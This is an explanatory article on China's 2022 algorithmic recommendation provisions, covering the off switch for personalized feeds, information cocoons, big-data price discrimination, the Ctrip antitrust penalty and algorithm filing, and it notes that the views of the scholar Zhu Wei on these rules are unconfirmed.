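# Zhu Wei's commentary on China's 2022 algorithm recommendation provisions

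## Zhu Wei and the 2022 Provisions

Zhu Wei (朱巍) is a Chinese legal scholar who comments publicly on internet regulation. One of the main Chinese regulations in that field is the Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation for Internet Information Services (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定, "the Provisions"), which took effect on 1 March 2022. They govern how apps and websites in mainland China use algorithms to choose, rank and distribute what people see. A search for Zhu's comments on the Provisions found no dated article, interview or press quotation. He may well have commented, but his view of them and his academic post at the time are unconfirmed.

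### From the draft to the final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released a draft of the provisions on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy. The final version was adopted on 16 November 2021 and signed on 31 December, according to the official order, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021) (国家互联网信息办公室 is the CAC's Chinese name). It was published in the first days of January 2022, two months before the rules took effect.

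The CAC issued the order jointly with the State Administration for Market Regulation (the market regulator), the Ministry of Public Security, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The draft had given the job to the CAC. Graham Webster, who compared the two versions for DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists this among five main changes. Under Article 3, the CAC still coordinates, and the other three enforce the rules within their own remits. Webster thinks the addition of the market regulator probably explains another of the changes, a new Article 15 that forbids platforms from using algorithms to obstruct other companies' services or compete unfairly.

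Article 19, which is devoted to older people, requires providers to consider what elderly users need when they travel, see a doctor, shop or deal with paperwork, and to watch for fraud aimed at them.

Kendra Schaefer, head of tech policy research at the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, singled out the ban on fake news as one of the most striking additions when she spoke to the Shanghai-based outlet Sixth Tone for *China’s New Algorithm Rules Take Aim at Big Tech Companies*. The idea was not entirely new, since Webster's summary points to a parallel clause in China's 2019 rules on online audio and video. Article 13, which contains the ban, also requires providers of online news to have a licence and to carry news only from organisations within a scope that the state determines, so even an accurate story from an unapproved source would break the rule.

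The last change removed a protection concerning user tags, which are labels such as "new parent" or "frequent traveller" that a platform attaches to users and then uses to select content. The draft of Article 10 barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version forbids only tags built on unlawful or harmful information. Users can still delete tags under Article 17, and Article 21 still prohibits one unfair use of tags in pricing, but no article now prohibits a biased tag as such. The date of any commentary on the Provisions therefore matters, because praise from the autumn of 2021 for the protection against biased tags refers to a rule that never came into force.

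### What the Provisions cover

"Algorithmic recommendation" has a wider meaning in the Provisions than in ordinary speech. Article 2 lists five types of algorithm, only one of which produces the personalized feeds most people would think of first.

| Type of algorithm | Everyday example | Articles that bear on it most directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generation or synthesis | Machine-written text, synthetic video | 9 (labelling), 13 (fake news) |
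| Personalized recommendation | A video feed built on viewing history | 10 (user tags), 17 (off switch) |
| Ranking and selection | A list of trending searches | 11 (what goes on top), 14 (manipulation) |
| Search and filtering | A search engine's results | 12 (transparency), 14 (manipulation) |
| Dispatch and decision-making | Assigning orders to food couriers | 20 (workers' rights) |

The provisions' list of five types of algorithm ends with "other such" technologies, so a new kind of system can still fall under the rules. The list included generation about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Under Article 9, a provider that finds unlabelled synthetic content on its service must label it before letting it spread further.

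Dispatch differs from the other kinds of recommendation because the person who needs protecting is a worker, not a reader or shopper. A delivery platform's algorithm "recommends" by sending a courier the next job. Article 20 requires platforms to protect couriers' and drivers' pay, rest and leave, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay, working hours and rewards. Sixth Tone reported that Chinese companies had faced accusations of using algorithms to exploit gig workers, as well as complaints about the algorithms' hold on users' attention and influence on prices.

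Not every provider has the same duties. Article 23 requires regulators to sort providers into grades, using criteria that include the number of users, the importance of the data and how far the algorithm interferes with what users do. This fits with a Chinese legal essay, published in translation by the Washington think tank CSIS, that recommends different regulatory paths for different types and severities of algorithmic harm. But the first criterion is of a different kind, namely whether a service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it can shape what the public thinks or move people to act together.

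That same test decides who must undergo a security assessment under Article 27 and who must register details of their algorithms with the CAC, a duty known as algorithm filing (算法备案). Two of the heaviest obligations in the Provisions therefore depend on a service's political and social reach. The wording leaves it unclear whether a shop would fall under either duty solely because its pricing algorithm could cost customers a great deal of money.

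### Content control and user protection

The Provisions run to 35 articles in six chapters. The ten articles in the chapter on "information service norms" mostly concern what platforms circulate, and the next seven concern users' rights. South China Morning Post's *China’s algorithm law takes effect to curb Big Tech’s sway* reported both the order to "promote positive energy" and users' new right to decline personalized recommendations, and described the Provisions as an effort to limit big companies' influence over opinion online.

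"Positive energy" is an official phrase for uplifting content in line with the state's values. Under Article 6, providers should spread it and uphold "mainstream value orientations". Article 11 makes this a design requirement. Platforms must set up ways for staff to intervene manually, and must show content that fits these values in the most visible places, including front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows.

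Article 11 requires platforms to adjust their trending lists, which seems to conflict with Article 14. Article 14 forbids providers to use algorithms to hide information, manipulate rankings or control trending searches in order to influence public opinion or evade supervision. The two articles are consistent if Article 14 is aimed at platforms that steer opinion for their own purposes or for a paying client, while the steering required by Article 11 serves the state. Article 14 also protects consumers more plainly, since it covers fake accounts and fake likes, comments and shares.

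Article 8, in the content chapter, protects users directly by forbidding algorithmic models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. It applies to both adults and children. Article 18 adds duties toward minors, who may not be shown content likely to lead them to copy dangerous behaviour.

In the user-rights chapter, Article 16 requires providers to tell users clearly that they use algorithmic recommendation and to publish the system's basic principles, purposes and main workings "in a suitable manner", which leaves companies much room to decide how much to reveal. Article 17 requires providers to let users turn off personalized recommendation. Douyin, Taobao, WeChat and Baidu all offered this option within about two weeks of the start date, according to TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022). Article 17 also requires providers to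 give an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights and interests. Article 22 adds a complaints channel with stated deadlines for a reply.

Two popular worries that recur in Chinese debate lie behind much of this chapter. An information cocoon (信息茧房) is a narrow range of content a person comes to see because they, or an algorithm, keep selecting more of the same. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the phrase in 2006. Big-data price discrimination (大数据杀熟, literally "using big data to fleece regulars") means using customer data to charge some people more for the same thing on the same terms. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) explains that loyal or high-spending customers are often the ones charged more.

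The Provisions treat the two worries very differently. Article 21 forbids unreasonable differences in price or other trading terms based on a consumer's preferences and habits. Information cocoons get no article of their own, and the term does not appear in the text. Apart from the off switch, the nearest thing is Article 12, which encourages providers to break up runs of similar content and to remove duplicates. (DigiChina's translation has "de-weighting" here, but the Chinese term, 去重, ordinarily means removing duplicates.)

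Sixth Tone called the rules the first of their kind in China. A Chinese commentary from the time went further. The title of its CSIS translation, *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, continues "China's Provisions are a World First". The commentary also dwelt on the difficulties of putting the rules into practice.

### Penalties

The fines under Article 31 are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,600 to 16,000 US dollars at the exchange rate of early 2022). Regulators first issue a warning or a public criticism and order the company to fix the problem by a deadline. They impose the fine and suspend "information updates" only if the company refuses or the case is serious. For a large video or news app, the suspension is surely the greater threat, because a feed without new material soon loses its audience.

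The fines also cover less than half of the rulebook. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert gives the list as Articles 7, 8, 9 (first paragraph), 10, 14, 16, 17, 22, 24 and 26. In substance these cover:

- internal safety management and the ban on addictive models
- labels on synthetic content and the rules on user tags
- manipulation of accounts and rankings
- disclosure, the off switch and complaints
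- algorithm filing and the display of the filing number

A separate clause, Article 33, applies the same range of fines in grave cases where a company obtains its filing with false materials.

Most of the remaining duties fall under Article 32, which sets no penalty itself and refers regulators to other applicable laws and rules. These duties include the content requirements for front pages, the news rules, the bans on unfair competition and price discrimination, and the protections for minors, elderly people and platform workers. They are not necessarily weaker, because the penalties under another law may be much harsher than a fine of 100,000 yuan. But a worker or shopper cannot tell from the Provisions what penalty a company would face for a violation. Article 12 appears in neither list, which is consistent with its wording, because it only encourages providers to act and ignoring it is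 not a violation.

### The Provisions and the Personal Information Protection Law

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since 1 November 2021, matters most here. Article 1 of the Provisions lists it as one of their legal bases, with the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and an older set of rules on internet services. The PIPL is a statute from the national legislature and ranks above the Provisions, which are a regulation issued by four government departments, although the South China Morning Post's headline uses the term "algorithm law". Under Article 2 of the Provisions, a statute prevails where the two differ.

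The Provisions and the PIPL overlap where an algorithm uses individuals' data to make decisions about them, which Article 24 of the PIPL governs. For price discrimination, that article may be more important than the Provisions. In *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, 温 and 朱 (2025) classify price discrimination as the "unreasonable differential treatment" that the article's first paragraph prohibits, and they treat that paragraph as the central clause against it. (They are Wen Shiyang, a law professor at Wuhan University, and Zhu Haoyu, who is not Zhu Wei.) Article 21 of the Provisions uses almost the same words, but it applies the existing prohibition specifically to algorithms and adds the market regulator as one of the enforcers.

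The Provisions also cover practices that a data protection law does little to regulate. Articles 11 and 14 apply to how platforms compile lists of trending searches. Such a list can be identical for every user in the country and depend on nobody's profile, so a law about personal information has little bearing on it. The Provisions also cover fabricated news stories that an algorithm writes and sends to everyone, where such a law is similarly limited.

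The division of labour also affects penalties. Article 31's modest fines apply only where no law or administrative regulation already provides a penalty. A platform that breaks the off-switch rule by misusing personal data may therefore be penalised first under the PIPL, where the 100,000-yuan cap would not apply.

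## Information cocoons and the right to switch off personalized recommendation

Zhu Wei's views on information cocoons and the off switch are also unconfirmed, but other Chinese commentators have said a lot about the subject. In *算法推荐带来“信息茧房”*, a 2025 report by the state broadcaster CCTV, Weng Zhihao, who teaches journalism at Fudan University, described two kinds of harm. Someone who keeps seeing the same material comes to think about problems in a fixed way, from one angle. When this happens to many people, prejudices deepen, rumours do more damage, and groups of users become hostile to each other, sometimes offline as well. A woman interviewed for the same report worried more about her father, who likes health advice and is now shown little else on his phone.

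Those are different problems. In *解构“信息茧房”*, Qu Runze and Xu Jinghong (2026) reserve "information cocoon" for the way similar information keeps flowing back to the same person. They use "echo chamber" for what happens in group discussion and "filter bubble" for what becomes visible to an individual. The father with his health videos may be in a cocoon without holding any extreme opinions. An off switch directly changes only what an app shows, so it could help him but do little about hostile groups.

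### What a platform must offer

Article 16 requires a platform to notify users but not to ask them first, so personalization can already be on when someone first opens an app. Liu Xingliang, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, told CCTV in 2025 that it was on by default.

Draft guidelines that Chinese regulators released in November 2021 would have required users to opt in to personalization. Angela Huyue Zhang, then director of the Center for Chinese Law at the University of Hong Kong, wrote that this could seriously harm technology companies. In the interview *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More* (2022), Project Syndicate reminded her of this and asked whether the Provisions, which only let users opt out, struck a better balance. The opt-out is certainly easier on the companies. Most people don't change default settings, so most feeds will probably stay personalized.

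The official Chinese text of Article 17 requires a platform to provide either an option that does not target the user's personal traits or a convenient option to turn off the algorithmic recommendation service. If the user turns the service off, the platform must stop providing it immediately. The "or" lets the platform choose which option to provide, and the word "convenient" (便捷) applies only to the second. Under an ungenerous reading that the wording permits, a company that offers a non-personalized version of its feed could argue that the article sets no standard for how easy that version must be to find.

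The second alternative is odd if taken literally. The Provisions also count ranking and search filtering as algorithmic recommendation, so an app that turned all of it off would have no way to order its content. Companies can sensibly turn off only the use of personal data in the ordering. Article 24 of the PIPL already required much the same thing. It obliges companies that push information or marketing by automated decision to offer an option not based on personal traits or a convenient way to refuse.

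Article 17 also lets users select or delete the tags about their personal traits that the platform uses for recommendation. This gives users finer control than the off switch, because someone can remove "new parent" after a miscarriage and keep the rest of a personalized feed. But the article doesn't stop a platform from inferring the same tag again from later browsing. Many recommendation systems also represent a user as a long list of numbers learned from past clicks, and the individual numbers may not correspond to interests that a person could recognise and delete.

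### Why switching off need not widen the feed

An app with millions of videos can show only a few at a time on a small screen, so it has to rank them. A personalized system estimates how likely each user is to watch each video and puts the most likely ones at the top. Without personal data, the simplest substitute is the average across all users, which gives everyone the same order and favours popular videos.

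A user's feed might be 80% cooking videos. If celebrity clips do best on average, switching off personalized recommendation may give this user a feed that is 80% celebrity clips, which is no more varied. Someone with an unusual interest, such as medieval coins, may be worse off, because videos about it will never be among the most popular nationally. The range of videos seen across the whole population may even shrink, since people who used to see different videos would now see the same ones.

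Other ways of ordering a feed have their own biases. Newest-first ordering rewards accounts that post constantly. A feed of only the accounts a user follows depends on the user's past choices, which may be narrow. Staff can pick items by hand, but Article 11 limits what they can choose for the most prominent places. The off switch in Article 17 lets people refuse profiling, which is worth having for its own sake, but it doesn't guarantee a more varied feed.

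### How apps introduced the switch

Douyin and the other big apps quickly added the option to turn off personalization in March 2022, which shows that it wasn't technically hard. Some companies also tried to persuade people to leave it on. TechNode, citing Economic Daily, reported that WeChat and the local-services apps Dianping and Meituan listed the personal information they collected and where they would share it.

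In *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, a comment published on 21 March 2022, the state-run China Daily complained that most apps hid the button for switching off personalized recommendations deep in their privacy and advertising settings. It took this as a sign that the companies didn't want to hand over control. The companies may have a more innocent reason, since a privacy menu is a natural place for an option about the use of personal data, but they presumably know that a user bored with a video feed is unlikely to look for it under "advertising".

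Hidden buttons only partly explain why people leave personalization on. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应*, ran a large questionnaire survey of Chinese users and found an "algorithm paradox". People said they were very concerned about algorithmic risks, but their behaviour often didn't match, and they weighed their concern against the convenience of recommendations. Users lose that convenience when they switch personalization off. Xu and Cheng propose moving from transparency towards "algorithmic literacy", because they think disclosure does little for people who can't use it.

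### The 2024–25 campaign and the anti-cocoon tools

In late November 2024 the CAC gave internet companies three months to fix their algorithms, with information cocoons among the main targets (Fortune, 2024). The four bodies that had issued the Provisions ran the campaign until February 2025. According to Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, the Ministry of Public Security's involvement suggested that criminal investigations would follow. That seems a lot to infer, since the ministry had already co-issued the Provisions.

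Caixin Global's *Tightening the Rulebook to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (January 2025) reported that regulators were compelling platforms, among other things, to let users manage their interest tags and turn off personalization. Article 17 had already required both for almost three years. Either many platforms had not complied, or they had complied in a way that regulators no longer accepted.

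Newer tools were meant to widen a feed while keeping it personalized. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) reports that by May 2025 Douyin had added a feature for evaluating content preferences and Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, had one called "Explore More". A CAC official quoted there conceded that the work still had shortcomings. CCTV reported the same month that a "cocoon assessment" charts a user's recent browsing, so that the user can see which interests dominate and add others. This addresses a weakness of the off switch, because users can seek variety directly without giving up recommendations they like.

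The right to switch off personalized recommendation still depends on people finding the setting. In *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”*, published in Guangming Daily on 17 September, Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie (2026) of the China Research Institute for Science Popularization repeated the complaint of 2022 almost exactly. They wrote that the "cocoon-breaking" tools sit several layers down in the settings menu, that platforms hardly ever promote them on the main screens, and that very few people use them. They gave no usage figures, so "very few" is their judgement. They also wrote that turning a tool on may give users only a "day trip" outside the cocoon, because the algorithm soon narrows the feed again unless they respond enthusiastically to the new material straight away.

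Wang and Zhang propose that regulators require platforms to display the tools prominently and tell users about them every year through pop-ups and opening-screen notices. Outside bodies would test how easy the tools are to find and publish a ranking. These measures look cheap and easy to check. Wang and Zhang also want platforms to give a head start to science content from a "white list" of approved institutions and well-known scholars. This might leave users better informed. Whether it would make their feeds more varied depends on who draws up the list, and favoring approved sources is an awkward way to broaden what people see.

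Guo and Lou, legal scholars at Shandong University, object to relying on individual rights in general. In *Governance Dilemmas and Institutional Responses to Information Cocoons of Algorithmic Consumers*, they argue that a consumer's rights to know, to choose freely and to refuse automated decisions can't deal with cocoons by themselves. The history of the switch supports this argument. Each of those rights requires a person to notice a problem, find a control and put up with the consequences, while the platform's default keeps operating without any action from the user.

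Young people do at least seem to notice. China Youth Daily's survey centre and the polling site Wenjuan asked 1,343 of them about algorithms, and Beijing Youth Daily's *每个人都应有不被算法支配的自由* (2026) gave the results on 3 July:

| Response | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Troubled by being "controlled" by big-data algorithms | 92.8% |
| Agree that algorithms should serve people | 89.4% |
| Most dislike frequent recommendations of similar information | 62.1% |

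The middle figure means little, since hardly anyone would say that people should serve algorithms. The last one is more informative because it concerns a specific annoyance that the switch and the newer tools are supposed to relieve. It doesn't measure how narrow anyone's feed is, and a person irritated by repetition at least knows there is something else to see. The newspaper mentioned that some young people turn off personalization or reset their accounts. More than four years after the rule took effect, it also called on platforms to provide a one-tap way to switch personalization off.

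### Do algorithms cause cocoons?

The best-developed case that recommendation systems create information cocoons comes from a Tsinghua University team led by Jinghua Piao, Jiazhen Liu and Yong Li, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The team combined large-scale data from information platforms with a model from statistical physics. According to Tsinghua University's summary, *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms*, two forces drive people into cocoons: the system matches users with items similar to those they liked before, and each positive response makes the next match closer. Depending on the strength of these and opposing forces, users end up with a diverse feed, in a partial cocoon or in a deep one.

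A calculation much cruder than the Tsinghua model shows why a mild preference is enough to narrow a feed. Suppose a feed starts as half cooking and half travel, and the user clicks on 60% of the cooking videos and 40% of the travel videos. Each day the app divides the feed in proportion to the previous day's clicks. Cooking has 60% of the feed on the second day and about 69% on the third. The ratio of cooking to travel grows by a factor of 1.5 with each update, so after ten updates it is about 58 to 1, and travel has less than 2% of the feed even though the user still clicks on 40% of the travel videos shown.

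The Tsinghua team found that negative feedback helps people get out of information cocoons. This makes the thumbs-down button useful, because it gives the system information that a missing click doesn't. The team's model also fits Wang and Zhang's "day trip". If an app adds unfamiliar topics for a while but keeps adjusting to clicks in the old way, the familiar topics will dominate the feed again. A lasting fix would have to change how the app adjusts, for instance by reserving a fixed part of the feed for other subjects.

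In *Simulation for Formation Mechanism of Information Cocoons Based on User-Algorithm Bidirectional Feedback*, Sun and Zhang found that the polarization of simulated users depended jointly on the strength of personalization, the users' openness and the diversity of their initial interests. The same app could therefore narrow what one person sees without harming another.

Qu and Xu looked for a similar combination in real people, using one statistical method that estimates a chain of linked relationships together and another that looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. Perceived personalization and cognitive bias reinforced each other and were associated with deeper cocoons. Cocoons were weaker among people who thought the algorithm was transparent, partly because they searched more actively and met more varied information and contacts. But Qu and Xu say they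 measured how personalized and transparent an algorithm seemed to users, not how it was built. People who feel stuck in a cocoon may well blame an overly personalized algorithm, which would produce some of the same correlation.

Zhang Yuze, in *Algorithms are not the culprit behind a polarised public*, thinks it is mostly a mistake to blame algorithms for polarization. He relies on research in which emotional and often extreme posts attracted more reposts, the reposts brought their writers more followers, and the larger following spread more such posts. He concludes that the basic structure of social networks rewards emotional and identity-based reactions. He also points out that exposure to opposing views sometimes backfires, and that disagreement over policy has not grown dramatically among ordinary citizens, so polarization must mean something else, such as dislike of the other side.

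If Zhang is right, turning off personalized recommendation won't do much to calm public debate, because people will still follow and repost each other. His argument is weaker against the narrower complaint that people are shown more of what they already watch. Reposting may explain why angry posts spread, but it doesn't explain why a man who watches health videos gets more of them. The Tsinghua model explains that, and the two accounts can both be true.

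There is less research on people who actually switch off personalized recommendation, and much of it doesn't examine whether they then see a wider range of content. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Personalized Content Recommendation Close on Continuous Use Intention*, studied how switching it off changes users' experience of social media and their intention to keep using the app. This matters to platforms, which could lose users, and to regulators who want to know the rule's drawbacks. A trial based at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (2025), is designed to test which messages lead people to use the switch. Its May 2025 registration contains a plan but no results. To measure whether people see a wider range of videos after switching off, researchers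 would need records of their feeds from before and after.

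## Price discrimination and algorithm filing

People outside a company can rarely see how its algorithm sets a price or orders a list, which makes two parts of the Provisions hard to enforce. Article 21 bans certain price differences, and Article 24 requires some providers to file details of their algorithms with the CAC. Zhu Wei's views on both articles are unconfirmed, including who he thinks should have to prove unlawful pricing and how trade secrets should be handled in filings.

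### What the pricing rules forbid

Article 21 of the provisions bans unreasonable price differences based on a customer's preferences and habits. Article 24 of the PIPL contains a similar ban and also requires transparent decisions and fair results. People can demand an explanation only of a decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and a company could argue that overcharging someone 200 yuan for a hotel doesn't meet that standard.

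Neither article bans different prices as such or defines "unreasonable". Chen Yinjiang, of a national society for consumer protection law, told the national legal newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报) that this vagueness causes much of the disagreement (*黄金会员比普通会员贵211元 APP订酒店遭遇大数据杀熟*, 2024). Companies regard a new-customer offer as ordinary marketing, while customers think it unfair to pay different prices for the same thing at the same time.

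The State Council's 2021 antitrust guidelines for internet platforms let companies justify unequal prices as offers to new users for a reasonable period or as random discounts under fair rules. Two customers who differ only in purchase history or preferences still count as being in the same conditions. These rules apply only to companies with a dominant market position, so a court need not apply them to Article 21, but a platform would probably offer the same justifications.

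### What a customer would have to prove

The newspaper's reporter used two accounts on a travel app to look up the same type of room at a Sanya resort hotel at the same time. Without coupons, the price was 2,910 yuan a night for the gold member and 2,699 for the ordinary member. Customer service first attributed the difference to a discount for newly registered users, and later said that without coupons the app shows a final price according to membership level. The second explanation is odd, since people expect a higher level to bring a lower price. The reporter couldn't check either explanation because the bill showed only the total.

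If the gold member sued, she would first have to show that the two offers were the same, including the cancellation terms and breakfast. Screenshots could show this. She would then have to connect the higher price to her personal traits and persuade the court that the difference was unreasonable. Pan Helin, an economist at Zhejiang University, told 法治日报 that consumers lack the technical means to identify the practice and that most cases remain suspicions.

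Random discounts make the second step especially hard. A traveller in Zhengzhou complained that three phones had shown fares of 400, 481 and 1,330 yuan for the same flight. When the reporter asked why air fares differed, customer service said the cause was a "surprise" offer given out at random, and suggested comparing prices on the accounts of family and friends and booking the cheapest.

Refuting that explanation would take many pairs of quotes. Suppose a tester sets up ten pairs of accounts, alike except that one account in each pair has a long purchase history, and looks up the same room on both at the same moment. If the discounts are random and the prices always differ, the loyal account has an even chance of getting the higher price each time, and the chance of that happening in all ten pairs is 1 in 1,024. A regulator could run this test at little expense, but a customer with one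 account can't. Even if the loyal account got the higher price in every pair, the platform could still argue that its new-customer discount was reasonable.

In January 2021 the China Consumers Association called for companies to bear the burden of proof, according to an earlier Legal Daily report, *大数据杀熟消费者维权难* (2021). Later that year, the PIPL shifted part of that burden to companies. Under Article 69, a company that harms someone by misusing personal information must pay damages unless it proves it was not at fault. But fault is rarely the main obstacle in a pricing case. The customer must still show that the company used her data to set the price and that the price difference was unreasonable.

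Few people sue over price discrimination. The same report cited a 2019 Beijing Consumers Association survey in which 56.92% of respondents said they had experienced big-data price discrimination. About 27% said they complained to a consumer association or the market regulator, roughly as many stopped buying from the company, and 17% put up with it. The report did not list lawsuits among the responses. Shi Jianzhong, then vice-president of the China University of Political Science and Law, argued for collective redress because a single consumer may not notice the practice or keep the evidence, and may find a remedy too expensive.

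Strong cases can also end in settlement. The lawyer Liu Xinyu told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that a platform that expects to lose will try to settle to avoid a judgment, and that most people who overpaid for a plane ticket will accept an offer of five or ten tickets. This is good for the customer, but it leaves later customers without a ruling to rely on.

One long-standing Trip.com customer, Hu, did win her case, and she had unusually good evidence. In 2020 she paid nearly 2,900 yuan for a hotel room and found at checkout that her invoice listed just under 1,400. The gold member in Sanya had no such document. A court in Zhejiang ruled for Hu in 2021 and awarded her nearly 4,800 yuan, Sixth Tone reported. The award is over three times the overcharge, which fits the triple damages that Chinese consumer law allows for fraud. People often cite the case as the first in which a Chinese court recognised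 big-data price discrimination, but the invoice showed only that Hu had paid more than the hotel's price, not that another customer had paid less.

Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu wrote in 2025 that consumers very rarely win price discrimination cases. They prefer to control the use of personal information to prevent companies from setting different prices in the first place. They also described a newer form of the practice, in which platforms exclude regular customers from promotions. This is harder to detect by comparing prices on two phones, since the list price can be identical on both.

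### Could personal prices help poorer buyers?

The economic objection to a strict ban is that a single price can exclude some buyers. Suppose a hotel room costs 300 yuan to provide, and one traveller would pay up to 1,000 yuan and another up to 500. With a single price, the hotel makes the most profit, 700 yuan, by charging 1,000 and selling one room. Charging 500 and selling two rooms would make a profit of only 400. With personal prices, it can charge one traveller 1,000 and the other 500, and both travel.

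Jiao Haitao (2025), in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径*, makes this argument and concludes that antitrust law shouldn't impose a blanket ban on personalized pricing. He wants authorities to examine the market and the overall effect in each case. This makes sense because small changes can reverse the result. If the second traveller would pay 800 yuan, the hotel's best single price is 800 and both people travel anyway. With personalized prices, the first traveller would then pay 200 yuan more and the second would be no better off.

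The objection is also strongest if the algorithm charges more to people who can afford more. But a platform can profit just as well by charging more to people who don't compare prices, and some of them are poor.

Wang Xiaoye, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives a different reply in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换* (2026). She describes personalized pricing as a systematic capture of consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price. In the first hotel example, both travellers pay the most they are willing to, so the hotel takes the entire gain. Wang rests the legal case on transparency and the right to fair dealing, not on total welfare. A customer who doesn't know that a price is personal has little reason to look elsewhere. Jiao also wants consumer law to secure transparent pricing and a way for customers to opt out, so his position is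 closer to Wang's than it first appears.

HKU Business School's *算法孿生* also warns that complete price equality may encourage tacit collusion, where rivals keep prices high without an explicit agreement. One possible reason is that a platform trying to attract a rival's customers with a low price would have to give its own loyal customers the same price. This makes a price war more expensive, so each platform has less reason to start one. That is a reason to be cautious about requiring identical prices, but Article 21 doesn't require them.

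### The new pricing rules and the Ctrip case

In December 2025 Chinese regulators issued rules on internet platforms' pricing, and in January 2026 they added rules on how platforms write and enforce their own policies. Xin's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* reports that the January rules stop platforms from charging different prices for the same goods or services "under similar conditions". A violation of this rule looks somewhat easier to prove than unreasonableness, although a platform can still say that a new customer and an old one are not in similar conditions. A commentary in the Chinese outlet Tide News, quoted by Sixth Tone, asked for clearer criteria to separate discrimination from legitimate promotions.

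On 7 January, the day of the announcement, Shanghai's internet regulator called in more than 20 platforms to discuss making their algorithms more transparent. The shopping platforms Pinduoduo and Dewu were among those that later announced measures against price discrimination. Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company, told Sixth Tone that open price differences would now largely disappear because screenshots made them too risky. She expected platforms to give new users bigger coupons instead, which is close to what Wen and Zhu Haoyu had already described.

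Provinces have also been legislating. TechWeb (2026) reported that Shandong's data regulations, in force since 1 December 2026, forbid platforms to use data and algorithms for "unreasonable differential treatment" of users. The regulations reuse earlier wording, and its meaning is still in question.

The largest recent penalty in online travel went to Trip.com Group, which runs the Ctrip platform, for monopoly abuses rather than price discrimination. The market regulator opened an antitrust investigation in January 2026 and announced a penalty of 5.179 billion yuan on 25 July, which *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty* (Chen, 2026) converts to US$765 million. The penalty consisted of 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains and a fine of 3.521 billion yuan, equal to 7.5% of the group's 2025 sales in mainland China. *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses*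 (Xinhua, 2026) reported that Ctrip also had to return 122 million yuan it had taken from hotels' deposits.

The regulator's announcement, which appears in Yicai's *滥用市场支配地位实施垄断行为 携程被罚没51.79亿元* (2026), describes two abuses. Ctrip demanded exclusivity from one class of hotels and rewarded them with more traffic. It required other hotels to give it the lowest price on the internet, and when it found a cheaper offer elsewhere, it cut the hotel's price on Ctrip with software or by hand. The lowest-price rule makes it hard for a rival that charges less commission to compete, because hotels can't offer a better deal through it, even though customers might seem to gain from the guarantee.

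The stated grounds for the decision against Ctrip do not include charging different consumers different prices. Wang wrote that the investigation had also touched on big-data price discrimination, and mentioned a guesthouse owner who said that Ctrip set or changed the prices of his dozen or so brands. The owner usually compared prices on two phones when he travelled. 魏 (2026), in *携程被罚51.79亿元*, reports that Ctrip accepted the decision in full and published 19 corrective measures.

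The day after the penalty, the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) published *携程51亿罚单之外的问题*, a commentary whose author had recently tried to book the same Ctrip hotel room as a friend and seen a different price. The friend's phone showed 568 yuan for Wednesday night and 979 for Thursday, yet booking both nights together cost more than the sum of the two. The author wrote that dynamic pricing, membership levels and coupons could each explain this, but none of these explanations could be confirmed. The gold member in Sanya had faced the same problem two and a half years earlier.

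### What algorithm filing involves

Filing gives the state some of the information that customers lack. The duty to file applies only to services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案？*, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao advise companies to read this test broadly. An earlier regulation on security assessments includes forums, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and mini-programs in this category, even when they are added features of another service. A shopping app with livestreams would probably have to file, but because of its livestreams, not its prices. Later regulations extended filing to "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter media, to the companies that supply their technology, and to providers of generative AI.

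The CAC opened its filing website on 1 March 2022, the day the Provisions took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). Under the official text of the Provisions, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the type of algorithm and its field of use, a self-assessment report, and a text for publication.
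2. If the materials are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to register them, issue a number and publish the entry.
3. The provider displays the number prominently on its site or app, with a link to the public entry.

Providers must also report changes within ten working days. The CAC issued a notice just before the provisions took effect that stressed firmer control over companies that can influence public opinion, according to TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022). The large platforms complied quickly, and the CAC's first public list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

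Under Article 25, registration depends on whether the filing materials are complete, not on whether the algorithm is fair, so filing is not approval. A service may already have been running for about eight weeks when it receives its filing number. Customers therefore cannot tell from a travel app's filing number whether its prices are lawful.

The procedure protects trade secrets by separating what the CAC receives from what the public sees. The self-assessment goes to the CAC, and Article 29 requires officials and assessors to keep business secrets confidential. The public gets the text the company drafted for publication. This division is sensible if the CAC examines the confidential part closely, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

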